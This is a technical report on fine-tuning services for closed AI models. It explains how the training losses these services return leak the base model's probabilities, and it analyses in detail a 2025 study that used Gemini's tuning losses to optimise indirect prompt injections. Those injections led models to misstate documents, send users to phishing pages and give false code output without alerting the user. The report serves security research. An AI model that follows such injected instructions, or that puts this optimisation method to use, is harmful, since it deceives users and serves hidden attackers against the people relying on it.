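# Fine-tuning interfaces for closed AI models: leaked training signals, access controls and the cost to developers

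## How a fine-tuning service works and what it returns

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained AI model on a fairly small set of examples, so that it does one task better or answers in a particular style. For example, an insurer might want a model to sort claims into its own categories, or a software firm might want code that follows its own conventions. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets a private variant. The original model is called the base model. Many base models are closed-weight, meaning that the company keeps their parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes) secret and lets people use the model only through its own systems. Customers submit data and settings and collect results through the fine-tuning interface, which is one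 of the few ways outsiders can influence the training of such a model.

The interface returns numbers about the training so that customers can tell how it is going, but the same numbers can help an attacker. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, submitted trial texts to Google's tuning service for its Gemini models and used the returned numbers as scores to build prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a web page or email so that a model reading it follows the attacker's instructions. The injections worked on the untuned Gemini models, and the researchers report that nothing distinguished their tuning jobs from honest ones. How far a provider can prevent this attack without making the service less useful depends on which settings customers control, which numbers the service returns, and how much each number covers.

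### One job from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, gives a small worked example. The customer starts with a text file of ten lines, the minimum OpenAI accepts. Each line holds a user's question about the weather in an American city and the response the customer wants, in this case a request to a weather-lookup tool with the city filled in. Ten examples are enough only for a demonstration. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud accepts up to ten million text examples.

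After uploading the training file, the customer creates a job, naming the base model, the file and a training method. The default method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the answers in the file. OpenAI also offers a method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which an automatic grader scores what the model writes. The customer can add a second file of examples used only for testing, and can choose some training settings (hyperparameters) or leave them on "auto".

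Then the provider checks the files. OpenAI's *Jobs*, a reference page for the programming interface, lists the states a job can pass through: validating files, queued, running, and succeeded, failed or cancelled. A failed job returns an error code and, if a file is at fault, usually that file's name. The check can cover more than formatting, since vendors also run classifiers over training files to look for malicious content, as Labunets and colleagues note.

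Training takes minutes or hours, depending on the size of the file. The customer can check on the job at any time, and can pause, resume or cancel it. In the guide's example, the job ends a little over 15 minutes after it is created. In that time, OpenAI's machines go through the ten examples ten times, one example per step, for a total of 100 training steps. The service records metrics during training and provides them in a downloadable results file at the end. If the customer asks, OpenAI can also send the metrics to Weights & Biases, a commercial tool for tracking training runs.

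When fine-tuning finishes, OpenAI gives the customer an identifier for the new model that begins with "ft:". The customer uses this identifier in ordinary requests in place of the base model's name. The model's parameters never leave OpenAI. Google provides an endpoint instead, which is an address inside the customer's own cloud project where the customer's software sends its requests.

### What the numbers measure

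A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks of about four characters on average in English. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take a prompt x and a desired answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₘ. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the answer tokens before it:

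P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of one token's probability is its log-probability, or logprob. It is zero when the model is certain of the token and becomes more and more negative as the token becomes less likely. Adding up the logprobs of the desired answer and flipping the sign gives the loss:

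loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

Suppose the desired answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02 (using natural logarithms). If the first token's probability drops to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.072 and its loss rises to 2.63. Anyone who knows either the loss or the probability of the answer can calculate the other.

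That conversion is uncertain in practice because vendors do not publish how they compute the loss they report, which may be a sum or an average over tokens and may include other terms. OpenAI's guide shows a sample result with a validation loss of 0.134. If that figure is an average per token, the model gave the tokens of the desired answers a typical probability of about 0.87.

Training pushes the loss down. At each step the provider's machines compute the gradient, a list with one number for every parameter that gives how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. They then shift every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

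new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Real systems use more elaborate versions of this update rule. The learning rate sets the size of each step. A high rate changes the model quickly but may overshoot, while a very low rate leaves it close to the base model, so the customer gets little for their money. OpenAI and Google Cloud both let the customer set a multiplier on a rate that the provider chooses. A customer who enters 2 doubles the usual step size but may not know what that size is.

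The batch size is the number of examples the machines process together in one step. According to OpenAI, larger batches mean fewer updates with lower variance, since the quirks of single examples partly cancel out. With a batch size of 1, each step's reported training loss comes from a single example, while a batch size of 32 combines the losses of 32 examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training file, so ten examples in batches of five take two steps per epoch, or six steps over three epochs. The last commonly used setting is the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the order of the examples. This order matters when reading the metrics closely. The Gemini service that Labunets and colleagues studied, for example, shuffled the examples before training, so it returned their losses in shuffled order.

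Services usually report validation loss and token accuracy alongside training loss. Validation loss is the same calculation on examples held out of training. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise, the model is memorising its training examples and getting worse at new ones, which is called overfitting. Token accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly. It is less precise than loss because a correct top prediction counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, while the loss is lower at 0.99.

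### Adapters and checkpoints

Changing every parameter of a large model for each customer is expensive, and so is serving the results, because the provider has to keep a separate full-sized model ready for each customer. It is cheaper to leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Google Cloud describes the product of a tuning job this way, as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original ones.

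The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A large model consists mostly of big tables of numbers, or matrices. One such matrix, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The tuned model then uses W + BA where the base model used W. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, under one per cent of the number in W. Google Cloud lets customers choose an adapter size from 1 to 16. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

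A checkpoint is a saved copy of the tuned model, or of its adapter, at one point in training. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, each with its own name and metrics. A customer whose model began to overfit in the final epoch can then go back to an earlier version. Google Cloud gives each checkpoint its own endpoint unless the customer asks for only the last one. A single job can therefore produce several usable models.

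### What the main services accept and return

Google has run two separate tuning services. Labunets and colleagues attacked the one in the Gemini developer API, which individual developers use to access Gemini. That service has had no tunable model since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025). Google said it planned to bring tuning back and pointed developers to its other service, Vertex AI, in the meantime. Vertex AI is part of Google's cloud business, and Google now documents it under the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google is still adding models to it, and supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini models is in preview, and Google Cloud also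 shows customers its training metrics in real time.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. It no longer accepts new customers, and remaining active customers can create jobs only until 6 January 2027, the date given in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

*Tinker*, from the company Thinking Machines, describes a service of the same name for fine-tuning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The customer writes the training procedure as a program on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines runs the heavy computation on its own processors. The service shows how much a provider can hand over to customers when it has no base model to keep secret.

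| Service | Settings open to the customer | Metrics reported | What the customer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Batch size, learning-rate multiplier, number of epochs, seed | Training loss, validation loss, token accuracy for both | A model name for use on OpenAI's systems, plus checkpoints | Closing; last new jobs 6 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Vertex AI) | Number of epochs, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier | Training loss, validation loss, token accuracy, number of predicted tokens, all updated live | An endpoint in the customer's cloud project, plus checkpoints | Open |
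| Google, Gemini developer API | Formerly number of epochs, batch size, learning rate | Formerly training loss at every step | Formerly a tuned model for use through Google | No tunable model since May 2025 |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker | The loss function and the whole training loop, as the customer's own code | Whatever the customer's evaluation code measures | LoRA weights to download | Open |

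The two live closed-weight services report much the same information but differ more in what they let customers set. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* lists no batch size parameter, so customers cannot choose to train on one example at a time, which OpenAI allows. Google lists the metrics it collects for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those for the newer models it now tunes could differ.

Two other large cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon, sell fine-tuning of closed models that they did not make. Microsoft's Foundry platform accepts job requests in OpenAI's format. The request in Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* has the same hyperparameter fields, optional validation file and scheme for naming the result. Customers therefore probably have similar controls, but the request format doesn't show which metrics the service returns. In April 2025, Labunets and colleagues examined the tuning of an Anthropic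 model on Amazon's platform, Bedrock, and found that the service set the batch size automatically and used a fixed seed. That survey is more than a year old, and these services often change their limits. In the months before it, OpenAI and Google both raised their minimum learning rates.

### How much an outsider can see

Security researchers sort attacks on models by what the attacker can access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the text that the model writes. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can use them to compute gradients. Grey-box access gives the attacker some internal numbers, such as losses or logprobs, but not the weights.

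When an attacker searches for text that makes a model give a particular wrong answer, black-box access shows whether each attempt worked but gives little hint of how close a failure came. A loss measures how close it came. An attempt that raises the probability of the wrong answer from one in a million to one in a thousand still nearly always fails, but it lowers the loss by almost 7, so the attacker knows to build on it. A gradient gives more information still, because it shows which changes to the text are likely to help before the attacker tries them.

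The level of access depends more on the interface than on the model, and one model can have several interfaces. A company may offer a chat service that returns only text, which is black-box access, and a tuning service that reports the loss on any example a customer uploads, which is grey-box access to nearly the same model. Closing one service does not close the other. Tinker gives its customers white-box access, which would badly compromise the secrecy of a closed model but does no such harm to Tinker's base models, because they are already public.

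Labunets and colleagues call this access grey-box, which is the more accurate label because an attacker sees metrics as well as the tuned model's text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), classes a closed model's tuning service as black-box access, reasoning that an attacker can only upload data and observe the output. That description is fair if "output" means only the tuned model's text.

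### Three risks

People may worry about any of three different problems with fine-tuning services, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

The outputs of a fine-tuning service may reveal information about the base model that the provider has chosen to withhold, such as how probable the model finds a given piece of text. If the service reports a loss on that text before training has changed the model much, the customer can estimate the probability fairly well. This endangers other users of the base model, who have nothing to do with the tuning job. The attacker has no interest in the tuned model and can discard it.

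The outputs may also reveal something about training data, both the huge collection used to train the base model and the file a customer uploaded, which may hold medical notes or private correspondence. Customers learn nothing new about their own file from seeing its losses. But an unusually low loss on some other record can hint that the record was in the training data of the model that produced the loss. Working out whether a record was in the training data is called membership inference. Gradients and adapter weights can reveal more than a loss does, and the danger grows when someone other than the data's owner receives them.

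Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and further training can weaken those refusals, whether or not the customer intends it. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples were sometimes enough to compromise a model's safety training. Hiding every metric would not prevent this, because the damage is in the tuned model itself. Likewise, filtering training files for harmful material offers little protection against someone who only wants to read the losses, since the text they upload need not look harmful.

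Research on fine-tuning security has mostly focused on this loss of safeguards and on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by something in the input. Li and colleagues reflect this focus by adopting a definition of a fine-tuning attack that requires changes to the model's parameters to make its behaviour go wrong. The attack on Gemini doesn't meet that definition, because it depended on the parameters hardly changing. The discussion below covers leaks about the base model and training data, which have had less attention. It addresses the loss of safeguards only where a control against it, such as vetting who may open a tuning account, also makes those leaks harder to exploit.

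## What a training loss reveals about a closed model

Several providers of closed-weight models have cut back the logprobs they return with ordinary answers. A tuning service that reports a loss for each training example reveals much of the same information. A customer can submit a chosen prompt and answer, then use the reported loss to estimate the probability the base model assigns to that answer after that prompt.

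### From a loss to a probability

The loss on an answer, the negative sum of its tokens' logprobs, is called cross-entropy. In general, cross-entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains why it reduces to this sum. At each position, the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, while the training file puts all the weight on the one token that comes next. Every other token has a weight of zero and drops out of the calculation, leaving only the negative logprob of the correct token.

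Suppose an answer has three tokens, and after a certain prompt the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. If rewording the prompt raises the probability of the last token to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the product is 0.02 and the loss falls to 3.91. A customer who saw only the two losses could tell that the new wording makes this answer about twice as probable. If two losses differ by d, one prompt makes the answer e^d times as probable as the other, and here e^0.69 is about 2.

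Fine-tuning can give a customer the loss for an answer the model would almost never write. During training, the system gives the model the correct text up to each position, regardless of what the model would have written, and records the probability the model assigns to the next correct token. This is called teacher forcing. With one example per prompt, the customer can therefore see when a new prompt has doubled the answer's probability.

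Many training systems average the loss over tokens instead of adding it up, which would make the two losses in the example 1.54 and 1.30. The textbook gives the average as the standard form for a batch, and describes fine-tuning as more training with the same cross-entropy loss on new data. Averaging over tokens doesn't affect a comparison of prompts for one fixed answer, because both losses shrink by the same factor. Averaging over several examples hides more, because a fall in one example's loss can cancel a rise in another's.

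A loss also leaks only limited information. It is one number about one piece of text the customer already has, and it doesn't include the model's weights or a list of its other likely answers.

### Keeping the model still

A training loss describes the model in training, and training is supposed to change the model. Someone who wants to measure the base model has to stop that from happening. Each update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the old parameters, so a rate of exactly zero would leave them as they were, and a rate very close to zero changes them by too little to matter. For a small step, the loss on the example just processed changes by roughly

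change in loss ≈ −learning rate × (sum of the squares of the gradient's entries)

Suppose that sum is 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step lowers the loss by about 0.1, so after a few steps it becomes harder to tell 4.61 from 3.91. At a rate of 10⁻¹³, one step changes the loss by about 10⁻¹¹. Even a thousand steps in the same direction would change it by only about 10⁻⁸, too little to show up in the figures a service normally reports. The more elaborate update rules in real systems also multiply each step by the learning rate, so the same reasoning applies.

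Rounding also helps, because computers store each parameter to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 10⁻¹³ to a parameter of 0.02 leaves the stored number unchanged.

The argument also holds for adapters. LoRA training usually starts with the matrix B full of zeros, so the product BA is zero and the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model. A tiny learning rate keeps BA close to zero for the whole job.

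A fine-tuning job with these settings leaves the base model effectively unchanged. The provider's machines run the customer's examples through it and send back the losses.

### Testing the argument on Gemini

All of this assumes that the service trains the model and reports its loss in the standard way, which an outsider can't see. Some services multiply a hidden learning rate by the value the customer sets. A service could also raise very small learning rates to some minimum, or report a loss other than plain cross-entropy. Google's documentation for the Gemini developer API did not cover how the service computed its training loss, so Labunets and colleagues had to infer what they could from outside, which they did before Google tightened the service's limits.

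The researchers first tested the learning rate by repeatedly sending the service the same examples and changing only the rate. The service accepted any value above roughly 10⁻⁴⁵. This limit was probably not deliberate, since it is about the smallest positive number the 32-bit floating-point format can hold. From there up to about 10⁻¹³, a range of 32 orders of magnitude, every job returned the same losses to the last reported digit.

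This result is what one would expect if the parameters had stopped moving. It would also occur if the service quietly replaced every tiny learning rate with the same larger minimum, but a second observation makes that unlikely. When a job with a small learning rate contained several copies of one example, the copies had identical losses, even though the service had processed them at different steps. If the model had been learning noticeably between those steps, the losses would have differed.

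The researchers still had to work out what the loss measured. It might have covered only the answer, or the prompt and the answer together, or it might have been something less standard, such as the loss used in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. To find out, they needed the base model's real logprobs, which the developer API didn't provide. Google's other service, Vertex AI, did return an average logprob for responses that the model itself had written. The researchers therefore compared training losses from the developer API with logprobs from Vertex AI. They had to assume that both services ran the same base model and that the Vertex figure was, as its name suggested, the total logprob of the response divided by its length.

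They first tried three prompts, which asked for a long essay on the benefits of exercise, something about elves and fairies, and a detailed explanation whose answer turned out to be about transistors. For each prompt they took the model's reply, cut it off at greater and greater lengths, and collected both numbers at each length. The training loss grew in proportion to the length of the reply, as a sum over tokens would and an average would not. The gap between the training loss and the total from Vertex stayed nearly constant as the reply grew, but it was a different gap for each prompt. This suggested a simple formula:

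reported loss = K(x) − [log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)]

Here K(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. (The paper has a plus sign where this formula has a minus, because it counts logprobs as positive numbers.) The researchers couldn't establish how the service calculated K, but they raise the possibility that the loss also covered the prompt's tokens. K would then be the loss on the prompt, perhaps including some hidden formatting tokens, because the total loss is the loss on the prompt plus the loss on the answer given the prompt.

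To check the formula, they cut the replies to ten open-ended questions to the same length and fitted a straight line between the average logprobs and the training losses. They repeated this with longer and longer replies, and the share of the variation that the line accounts for approached 1, a perfect fit.

The formula predicts this. K varies between prompts but doesn't grow as replies get longer, while the differences between the replies' total logprobs do grow. If K varies by about 10 from prompt to prompt, it will hide differences of 5 between the totals but have little effect on differences of 200.

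This is good evidence that the reported loss contained the log-probability of the answer, but weaker evidence that the two services ran the same model. Text that is predictable to one good language model is usually predictable to another, so the values for ten long replies might match closely even if Vertex ran a slightly different version.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy pointed out that it demonstrated the attack on a single service, and the researchers agreed that others should be studied. That service has had no models to tune since Google withdrew the last one. The argument about small learning rates applies to any service that trains by gradient steps, but the formula with K describes one Google product as it worked before the 2025 changes.

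### When the answer is short

A near-perfect fit on long replies is of limited use to an attacker, who often wants a short answer, such as a false figure in reply to a question about a document, and compares prompts that differ by only a token or so. Changing the prompt also changes K. In the three-token example, the better wording lowered the loss on the answer by 0.69. If it also raised K by 1, the reported loss would rise by 0.31, and an attacker relying on the reported loss would discard the better prompt.

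Labunets and colleagues tested how much this mattered with three trivia questions, which asked for Scooby-Doo's breed, the first president of the United States and the name of the spy codenamed 007. They made ten variants of a question by adding a random token to the end, using only variants that the model still answered correctly. Then they picked the variant with the lowest training loss and checked its rank among the ten according to the logprobs from Vertex. They did this 100 times for each question, with fresh random tokens every time. The service returned its losses in shuffled order, but the shuffle was predictable enough that they could match losses to variants.

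For all three questions, the variants chosen by training loss were concentrated in the top few of the ten places. If the loss had contained no information about the answer, the choices would have been spread about evenly across all ten, with an average rank of 5.5. Choosing by training loss didn't always find the best variant, but it did clearly better than picking at random.

It's a little surprising that the ranking remained accurate. A random token at the end of a question is improbable, so if K were the loss on the prompt, it could easily vary by several units between variants. K may have included less than the full prompt loss, or the most improbable tokens may also have disturbed the answer most, in which case K would have helped order the variants correctly. The published measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

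The test used only three questions, all with famous answers that the model was already giving. An attacker instead starts from an answer the model is unlikely to give. The researchers had little choice but to use the model's own responses, because Vertex supplied logprobs only for those.

The trivia test was probably harder than the attacker's task. When a model is almost certain that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane, one stray token hardly changes the loss on that answer, so even small changes in K can alter the ranking. The loss on an improbable answer can change much more. Labunets and colleagues did not directly measure the ranking for improbable answers, but their attack on Gemini worked better with the real losses than with random numbers in their place.

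### Why a noisy ranking is enough

An automated search for persuasive text produces variants, scores them, keeps a good one and continues from there. The search can succeed if it uses the scores to choose a better-than-average variant more often than not, even if the scores don't always identify the best one. This is enough because gains accumulate from round to round, while a bad choice usually sets the search back by no more than a round or two.

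A simple model shows how much noise such a search can tolerate. Suppose the true effects of the variants follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the measured scores follow a bell curve too and have a correlation of r with the true effects. The variant with the best score out of ten is then, on average, better than a typical variant by

expected gain ≈ 1.54 × r × s

With perfect scores (r = 1), the gain is 1.54s per round. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.77s, and with no correlation it is zero, the same as guessing. Halving the correlation therefore about doubles the number of rounds needed, though the searcher can make up some of the difference by trying more variants per round. With 100 variants, the factor rises from 1.54 to about 2.5. Making the scores somewhat noisier only slows the search, so a provider would have to push the correlation close to zero to stop it.

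An attacker could not have reduced the errors in Gemini's losses by repeating a measurement. Random noise averages out over repeated measurements, but the service returned the same loss, with the same error, every time for the same example.

This is a problem in derivative-free optimisation, the branch of mathematics that studies how to find the lowest point of a function from its values alone. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) shows that when the values are noisy, no method can be sure of shrinking its error faster than in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of evaluations. The paper also presents an algorithm that achieves this rate using only yes-or-no comparisons of which of two points is lower, so in that setting knowing the actual values doesn't improve the rate. If the same holds even roughly for text, a service that hid its loss values but still let customers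 see their order would be protecting very little.

That condition may not hold, because these results concern smooth functions of continuous quantities. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026), which reviews the research on comparisons, notes that the existing guarantees depend on assumptions about the function's structure, and that some algorithms need to know in advance how smooth the function is. Text is not smooth in this sense, since swapping one token for another can leave the loss unchanged or raise or lower it sharply. The mathematics makes it plausible that rankings are enough, but only experiments on actual models can show whether they are enough for text.

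### What a gradient would add

Someone with a gradient would not have to try every variant to score it. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to the input shows how the loss would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Anyone who has it can estimate the effect of replacing a token without running the replacement:

change in loss ≈ sum over the list of (gradient entry × change in that number)

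In a text of 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about three million ways to replace a single token. A searcher who sees only losses learns about these replacements one at a time, whereas one gradient gives an estimate of how each of them would change the loss. The estimates are rough because the gradient is accurate only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so the searcher still has to test the most promising replacements. But testing a short list takes far fewer tests than sampling blindly from millions.

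You can estimate a gradient from losses by nudging the input in random directions and measuring how the loss changes, but this takes many steps. According to *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019), if there are n quantities to adjust, methods that sum up such random nudges need steps n times smaller than methods with an accurate gradient, and so take n times as many. A customer of a tuning service also can't make such small changes to the input, because the service accepts only whole tokens.

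Gradients are still more informative than function values when the measurements are noisy. For strongly convex (bowl-shaped) functions, *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* compares a lower limit on error proportional to 1/√T after T noisy values with an error proportional to 1/T after T noisy gradients. Ignoring constants, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 100 noisy gradients or 10,000 noisy values.

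Methods without gradients do not always converge more slowly. In *Noisy Optimization*, Cauwet and Teytaud (2016) constructed a method for quadratic functions that uses only comparisons and still matches the 1/T rate of gradient methods, provided that the noise follows a bell curve. Neither condition fits Gemini's losses well, because the function jumps from token to token and the error comes from a fixed term that depends on the prompt. A gradient would almost certainly have made the search on Gemini cheaper. Without one, an attacker needs more examples, and therefore more tuning jobs and more waiting time.

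## The 2025 experiment on Google's Gemini models

Labunets and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested whether such noisy losses are enough to find text that hijacks a real model. They used the losses from Google's tuning service to strengthen 40 existing prompt injections, then tried them on two untuned Gemini models. The attack success rate rose from 27.5% to 65.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the newer of the two, and from 42.5% to 82.0% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Random text around an injection also made it work more often, so the losses account for only a little over half of each rise.

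### The attacker's aim

The attacker in the study is an outsider who wants to take over someone else's conversation with a model. They plant an instruction in ordinary English, such as an order to misstate a research paper's conclusion, in a document and wait for a user to ask the model about that document. The attack works if the model follows the instruction instead of the user's request.

An injection has to fit the place where the attacker hides it. In a calendar entry it must be short, and in program code it must stay inside a comment or the program breaks. The researchers therefore kept every injection under 500 characters and avoided line breaks in those meant for code.

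The researchers also required the attack to go unnoticed. Gemini often spotted an odd instruction and told the user about it. In one reply, it said that a program was meant to calculate the area of a circle with a radius of 5, but that a comment in the code said to give the output as 10. The researchers counted such replies as failures because anyone reading them would know something was wrong.

The method searched for 40 tokens of extra text to place around the English instruction, which stayed the same. It favoured text that lowered the reported loss on the attacker's desired answer, because a lower loss generally means the answer is more probable.

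### Forty cases and a stricter judge

The injections came from PurpleLlama, Meta's published collection of security tests for language models. Each case has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a user's question about a document, and an instruction hidden in the document. Security researchers call this an indirect injection because the instruction is in material the model reads rather than in the user's message. Some hidden instructions tell the model to ignore its earlier orders. Others are worded as if they switch the model into a special mode, or surround the order with a large amount of information.

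PurpleLlama has about 55 indirect cases. The researchers excluded those that hide the instruction in an unusual encoding, because Gemini didn't follow such instructions, and drew 40 at random from the rest.

Each case comes with a yes-or-no question about the reply, which a second model, in this study OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers to judge whether the attack worked. The researchers found Meta's questions too loose. The question for the circle program asked only whether the reply contained "10", so Gemini's warning to the user would have counted as a success for the attacker. Another question also led the judge to miss a real success because the reply said "one hundred" in words. The researchers rewrote the questions by hand so that a reply counted only if it gave the attacker's answer without mentioning any trick or override.

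Because of this change, these rates aren't comparable with other published PurpleLlama scores. The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-4o agreed with human readers. But GPT-4o scored every version of the attack, so its mistakes probably affected the overall rates more than they affected the differences between versions.

### What the losses added

A search that tries many texts and keeps the best one will find some improvement by luck. To measure how much, the researchers ran a control that used the same search but with random numbers in place of the losses.

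| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified injection | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with reported losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Gain from the losses alone | 21.5 points | 20.7 points |

One line of the paper gives 63.5% for the full method on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is probably a mistake, since the results table and a later passage both give 65.3%, and the abstract rounds that figure to 65%.

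The losses therefore added about 21 points on each model, or between eight and nine cases out of 40, on top of the random search's gains of 16 points on Flash and 19 on Pro. This multiplied the random search's success rate by about 1.5 on Flash and 1.3 on Pro. Press coverage tended to merge the two gains. For example, Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025) reported success rates more than double the baseline. That is right for Flash and slightly too high for Pro, but the article attributed the random search's gain to the leak as well.

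Part of the random search's gain comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. Each search ran for 45 rounds, and they reported the best result for each case, while the unmodified injection had only one version. In 15 of the 40 cases the original instruction was ambiguous, so they also started the search with a plain English phrase telling the model to follow a new instruction. The unmodified injections didn't have this phrase.

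The success rates during the search are further evidence that the losses were useful. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the control's rate hardly changed from round to round, which suggests most of its gain came from the starting text. The search with real losses kept improving, mainly over the first 10 to 20 rounds on Pro and until about round 35 on Flash.

The search achieved this even though the researchers' method of undoing the service's shuffling matched about 7% of the losses to the wrong text. An attacker with correctly matched losses might have gained a little more than 21 points.

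Success also depended on what the injection was meant to do. The full method sent the user to a fake password-reset page in only about 10% of attempts on Flash and 20% on Pro. The researchers think Google had trained the models to resist phishing. False claims about what a piece of Python code would output succeeded in 80% of attempts on Pro but only 40% on Flash, perhaps because Flash, the newer model, was better at reading code. In the remaining scenarios, the attack succeeded more than half the time on both models. Many of these involved misleading answers about a document, which are hard to train against in general because whether an answer is harmful depends on what the document says and what the user needs.

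### Time and money

Each case required 90 tuning jobs, and each job returned losses for 1,000 trial texts. A job took about 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro and up to 40 minutes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so one case took about 15 hours on Pro and up to 60 hours on Flash.

The attack cost about $8 for all 80 searches, at 18 cents per case on Pro and 2 cents on Flash. Google charged nothing for tuning in November 2024, so the researchers paid only for the ordinary model replies they used to check progress. Running many jobs at once from a single account slowed the jobs down, but the researchers never reached a limit on the number of jobs. On a service that charges for training, the 90,000 training examples per case would probably make up most of the bill.

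The random search needed no tuning jobs and took about 15 minutes per case. It succeeded 61% of the time against Gemini 1.0 Pro, while the attack that used the losses succeeded 82% of the time but took 15 hours. Against Flash, the random search succeeded 44% of the time, and the attack using the losses reached 65% after 60 hours. A spammer who sends thousands of emails and doesn't mind which ones work might not bother with the losses, but they are more useful to an attacker with one valuable target and an injection that keeps failing.

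The researchers didn't run a random search for 15 or 60 hours. More time probably wouldn't have helped much on Pro, where the search's success rate barely changed over 45 rounds.

### Attacks on other Gemini models

A tuning service for one model could also endanger other models if injections built with it also work on them. Labunets and colleagues tested this by trying their finished injections on other Gemini models without further searching. The table gives the results at the models' default settings.

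| Built on | Tried on | Unmodified | Random numbers | Reported losses | Gain from the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points |
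| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

The attacks transferred well to other models, as the paper says, but injections from the random search transferred almost as well. Injections built on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded against 2.0 Flash, the newest model tested, 89.0% of the time when the search used real losses and 85.5% when it used random numbers. The researchers suggest that 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions, including injected ones.

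By contrast, the gain from using the losses stayed above 20 points when the second model was nearly the same as the first. Google offered Gemini 1.0 Pro under several version names, and injections built using the losses from one version succeeded about 88% of the time on the others. Injections from the random search succeeded 62% to 67% of the time.

The losses seem to have mostly helped the search find text suited to one model, and to have helped much less on a different one. If the same is true of newer models, a provider that offers tuning only on an older model exposes its newest model to less extra risk than the transfer rates suggest, unless the newest model is only a slight revision of the tunable one.

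### How firm the numbers are

The paper reports an uncertainty of about 4 points on each of its main results with real losses. That figure comes from scoring the same 40 cases 20 times, so it measures how much Gemini's replies vary between runs, not how much the results would change with 40 different injections. With only 40 cases, that second uncertainty could be as much as 15 points either way on a single success rate, and is roughly 13 points on the gap between the full method and the control. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could be 10 points or 30.

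The results of the control, a random search, also varied. Texts it chose on Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, while texts it chose on Flash succeeded 71.5% of the time on Pro. Using the losses would have added only about 10 points on Pro compared with the Flash texts. The paper reports one random search per model, and several would have given a steadier comparison.

Reporting the best of 45 rounds can also make an attack look better than it is. Suppose 45 texts each work half the time and the researchers score each one on 20 replies. The best will appear to work about 75% of the time by luck. The control had the same advantage, so this affects the 21-point gap less than the headline rates. The effect was probably small on Gemini 1.0 Pro, because the chosen injections did no worse when the researchers scored them again on the near-identical versions. The paper has no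 similar check for Flash.

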